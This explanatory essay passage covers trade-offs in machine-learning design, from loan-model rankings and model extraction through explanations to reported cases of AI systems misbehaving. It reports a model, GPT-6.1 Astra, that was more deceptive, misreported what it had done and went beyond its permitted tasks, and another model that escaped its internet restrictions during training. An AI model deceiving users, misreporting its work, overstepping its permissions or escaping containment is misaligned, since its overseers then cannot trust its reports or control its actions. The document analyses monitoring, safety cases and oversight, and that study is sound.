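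Treating small differences as ties helps, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose the bank ranks models by their rate of severe errors, and uses accuracy when those rates differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Model A has a severe-error rate of 0.40% and an accuracy of 85%, model B has 0.48% and 87%, and model C has 0.56% and 89%. B ranks above A and C ranks above B, both on accuracy, but A ranks above C because its severe-error rate is 0.16 points lower.

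These rules work well together in practice. A bank can set limits on the harms it will accept, then use weights to choose among the models that meet them. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) warn that developers may resolve conflicts between principles haphazardly, letting one dominate without properly weighing the risks and benefits.

Another option is to show people the available models before anyone decides how much weight each goal gets. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Keeping Designers in the Loop* for predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. They generated a series of models that traded overall errors against disparity, measured as the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in the number of false positives and one in the number of false negatives. Reducing the disparity from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253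 to 1,651. People who explored the models on an interactive display understood the trade-off better, but they chose very different models, so someone still had to decide whose choice would count. Almost half also reported a change in how much they trusted such algorithms, some upwards and some downwards.

### What an explanation gives away

Explanations can conflict with goals other than accuracy. A bank that explains its decisions discloses something about its model, and perhaps about the people whose records it used. The disclosure is easiest to calculate for a linear score,

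$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b,$$

where $x$ is the applicant's file, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose a competitor can submit invented files and see their exact scores. A file of zeros reveals $b$. A file with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere scores $w_1+b$, which reveals $w_1$, and so on. The competitor needs $d+1$ queries for $d$ inputs, or 21 for 20 inputs. Realistic files work just as well if they differ enough to give $d+1$ independent equations. But if the bank sends a single explanation that lists the weights, the competitor learns $w$ at once, and can work out $b$ if the explanation also gives the score.

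Leaving out the weights may not help much. If the bank treats the inputs as independent, the SHAP share of an input in a linear score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If debts of €500 a month get a share of −10 points in one letter and debts of €900 get −30 in another, the weight must be $-20/400=-0.05$ points per euro, and the average debt must be €300. Two letters are enough to recover every weight if the applicants differ on every input.

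A counterfactual explanation discloses less, but still more than a bare refusal. Someone who sees only approvals and refusals could find the debt level at which the decision changes, to within €1, by repeatedly halving a €1,000 range, which takes about ten queries. A letter saying that the bank would have approved the loan with a debt of €600 or less reveals that level immediately. For a linear score, $d$ independent points of this kind determine the whole boundary between approval and refusal. Copying a more complicated model takes more letters, because each one describes the model only near a single case.

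Explanations can also leak training data. Vargas and Canedo (2026), in *A Requirements Engineering Perspective on Explainability Privacy Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, cite research showing that lists of important features and counterfactual explanations can help an attacker find out whether a person's record was in the training data. The attack can work because models often fit the records they trained on more closely than new ones. An explanation may reveal this difference, for instance by showing that small changes to a record hardly affect the output. If the model was trained on records from a clinic that treats one disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Explanations that use past cases carry a more obvious risk, since a letter that justifies refusing a loan by describing three borrowers who defaulted discloses information about those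 borrowers.

One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the output. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the loss of accuracy is usually minor but can be considerably greater for minorities with few records. The noise can also make explanations less precise, so a bank that protects past borrowers this way may be able to tell new applicants less about its decisions.

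Disclosure can also invite gaming. If applicants learn that having more than three credit cards counts against them, some will cancel one the day before they apply. This raises their scores without improving their ability to repay, and it puts applicants who don't know the trick at a disadvantage. Sanderson and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may need to limit transparency to keep a system fair. That doesn't apply to every factor. An applicant who pays off a debt because the bank told her it mattered has become a better risk, so the bank loses nothing by disclosing that factor. A bank can reduce the conflict by scoring facts that are hard to change without also changing the risk.

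### Different explanations for different readers

Many of these conflicts become easier once the bank stops looking for one explanation that suits everybody. Sanderson and colleagues advise designers to ask to whom a system should be transparent and what information those people need. For the loan model, the answer might look like this:

| Reader | What they need to do | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
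| Applicant | Find a mistake and contest the refusal | The entries that caused it and the values that would have changed it |
| Auditor | Check the letters and look for discrimination | The formula and a large sample of decisions, in confidence |
| Developer | Find and repair faults | The whole model and, under access controls, the training records |

The Court of Justice's ruling on trade secrets allows a similar division, since an authority or court can examine material that the company withholds from the customer. The division protects the applicant only if the auditor compares the letters with the formula. Otherwise a bank could send applicants agreeable but false explanations and give the real ones only to its developers.

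Vargas and Canedo's study supports dividing explanations by role. They held one 100-minute discussion with eight professionals: a developer, a machine-learning engineer, a project manager, a product owner, a privacy specialist, a compliance specialist and two decision-makers. The group thought that explaining a model's general behaviour was safer for privacy than explaining single decisions, which might expose individual records. But the safer choice depends on whether the bank is trying to protect borrowers' records or its own formula, since a general explanation that lists the weights of a linear score reveals the formula without exposing any borrower.

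Companies that make language models use a similar division for chains of thought. OpenAI's monitors read a model's raw reasoning, but outside developers receive only a summary. When the company introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw text. A rival could train its own model on that text, much as a competitor could copy a loan score from its explanations. Hiding the text also means OpenAI doesn't have to train the model to make every line fit for customers, which helps keep the reasoning monitorable.

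Showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning disadvantages those who rely on it as an explanation. The summary explains the answer only if it matches the reasoning text and that text reflects what produced the answer. Users cannot check the first condition without the raw text, and reading the raw text would not be enough to check the second. An outside auditor with access to the raw text could at least compare it with a sample of summaries.

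### How companies settle these conflicts

Indykov, Wohlrab and Strüber (2025), in *Quality trade-offs in ML-enabled systems*, interviewed six people at four Swedish companies that build or maintain machine-learning systems for other businesses. Three of the companies reported a conflict between accuracy and explainability. Their more complex models gave better outputs, but staff could hardly explain how the models produced those outputs.

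At one company, the client alone decided whether explainability took priority. Its clients rarely asked for explanations and accepted black boxes that worked. When a client did care, the team used a simpler model or combined a readable model, such as a decision tree, with a complex one. A second company did the same. A third, which maintains existing systems, was the only one to name explainability among its priorities, and it used LIME and SHAP to explain its models. When a client required explainability, the company usually put it ahead of ease of maintenance and charged for the extra work. The remaining company did not report a conflict involving explainability, but when accuracy conflicted with the budget, its team agreed with the client on a minimum acceptable accuracy.

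These answers include rough versions of all three decision rules, though nobody seems to have written down numerical weights. The interviews also show how easily a team can pursue the wrong goal. One team worked hard to make a speech-recognition module more accurate before it understood that the client mainly needed speed.

Six interviews in one country are too few to show how common these habits are, but they raise a problem that a larger sample would not remove. Loan applicants need the explanation, but the developer's client is the bank that pays for the model. If the bank sees no use for explanations, a developer who follows its priorities will leave them out, unless a law requires them or somebody speaks for the applicants. Vargas and Canedo's group had the same gap, because it included nobody subject to such systems' decisions.

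Members of that group agreed that stronger privacy protection makes explanations more generic and less useful. The product owner called the choice of how much to explain a governance decision that depends on legal risk, performance and people's expectations. One decision-maker complained that there was no clear reference for how much explanation is enough, so each team decided alone and had trouble justifying its decision later. Participants also wanted different explanations for different purposes. To trust a system, they wanted an explanation that made sense for their role, and the privacy specialist reported feeling less comfortable when given too much detail. For audits and disputes, they wanted an explanation that would stay consistent over time.

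The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that much of the research community still evaluates models only by their accuracy on a task. It calls for researchers to also test transparency, robustness, security, safety and computing performance, and finds that how these qualities trade off is not well enough understood in either science or practice. It describes explanations as "data debuggers", which help engineers find accidental correlations like the asthma rule, but notes that using them takes a lot of labour.

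For safety, the National Academies propose a stricter kind of limit. Engineers would divide a task into scenarios, estimate how much harm a failure could do in each, and train the system to keep the risk below a set tolerance for a whole range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. If $q_j$ is the frequency of scenario $j$, $p_j$ the probability of a failure in it and $h_j$ the harm, the requirement is

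$$q_1p_1h_1+q_2p_2h_2+\dots\leq\text{tolerance}\quad\text{for every plausible set of frequencies.}$$

Suppose model B's severe-error rate is 0.3% in ordinary years and 0.9% in recessions, and all severe errors count equally. Its overall rate of 0.4% would then correspond to one recession year in six. B stays within the 0.5% limit if at most one year in three is a recession. A bank that wanted protection against worse times would have to reject B, even though it passed the original test.

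This makes the bank state which conditions it is prepared for. But the National Academies acknowledge that a single model designed for every condition may be extremely cautious and perform poorly in ordinary ones. They suggest research on systems that adapt or switch between models as conditions change.

### OpenAI holds back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment (how well a model does what people want). According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user.

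Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways and was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and making sure it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment.

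Persistence could conflict with staying within authorised limits. An agent that lacks permission to open a database can stop and ask, or look for a way around the restriction. Training that rewards finished tasks may encourage both honest persistence and the workaround. With a weighted sum of the two goals, enough extra persistence could have offset the unauthorised actions. OpenAI instead applied a minimum standard for authorised behaviour, so greater persistence could not make up for a failure to meet it.

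One failed model does not show that the conflict is unavoidable. A model that kept trying within its permissions and asked before going beyond them would do better on both goals. OpenAI apparently hopes to build one, since it plans to give the same base model further reinforcement learning. The press reports do not give the pass mark or the model's scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short.

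GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard for how a model behaves, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern what a model is capable of. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. If a model reaches either level, the company must have sufficient safeguards, and it can release the model once they are in place. A more secure server would not have corrected GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior.

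### Safety cases

Meeting a threshold shows reviewers that a score is high enough, but gives them no reason to believe it will hold in use. Engineers in other safety-critical industries provide such reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

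A safety case for loan model B might start from the claim that no more than 0.5% of its decisions will be severe errors. The test result of 0.4% is evidence for this, but the bank would also have to argue that future applicants will resemble those in the test, that the sample was large enough, and that staff would notice a rising error rate and could stop the system in time. A reviewer could accept the test result and still reject the case because the bank had not addressed recessions.

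On 28 September 2026, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A training run needs its own safety case because a model can do harm before release. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model had escaped its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

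The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards in a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, which do not cover the use of finished models. Under these guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit their tests, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and keep automated graders from seeing chains of thought. They should also let models attack the containment system to find gaps in it, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

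IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The veto works like a minimum standard applied to the reviewers' judgments, because one manager's approval cannot outweigh another's objection.

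By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases. OpenAI relies on monitoring as one layer of protection. Monitoring works only if the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing, so the argument for safety depends partly on how readable the model is. If a new design made the reasoning harder to follow, a safety case that relied on reading it would be weaker, even if the model did no more harm in tests.

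In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but did not think that following all of them would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was that a list of known risks leaves out unknown ones. He also wanted a developer to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it.

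### Who sets the standard and who judges it

In all of these decisions, OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. A bank in that position could easily protect its favourite model. If it preferred A, it could wait for the results and then set the limit on severe errors at 0.65%. A would pass and C would fail, which would make the limit look strict. A company could also keep the limit and choose easier tests.

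Most of the checks on such decisions have been internal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the model-evaluation organisation METR, describes three developers' policies that set conditions for halting development. The three developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a safety advisory group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the leadership and a board committee, and Google DeepMind refers serious cases to its own councils and Google's.

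One reply is that developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else has access. They may also be willing to apply a standard that hurts them. OpenAI gave up a release on the day its rival Anthropic launched a new model, which is some evidence of that willingness. But Thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The evidence is therefore weaker, since a company has commercial reasons to hold back an agent that misleads its customers. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

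Another reply is that developers no longer decide entirely alone. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which makes it harder to change a threshold quietly after a bad result. But publishing a threshold does not ensure that it is strict enough. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety verification. OpenAI replied that governments have a necessary role in setting broad standards.

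Common standards would also weaken the incentive to set a low bar, because a cautious company would lose less to its rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a further proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on capability levels and show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each one. For the first level, the evidence would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

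The companies would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests basing it on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but an independent auditor could not verify them without access to its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.
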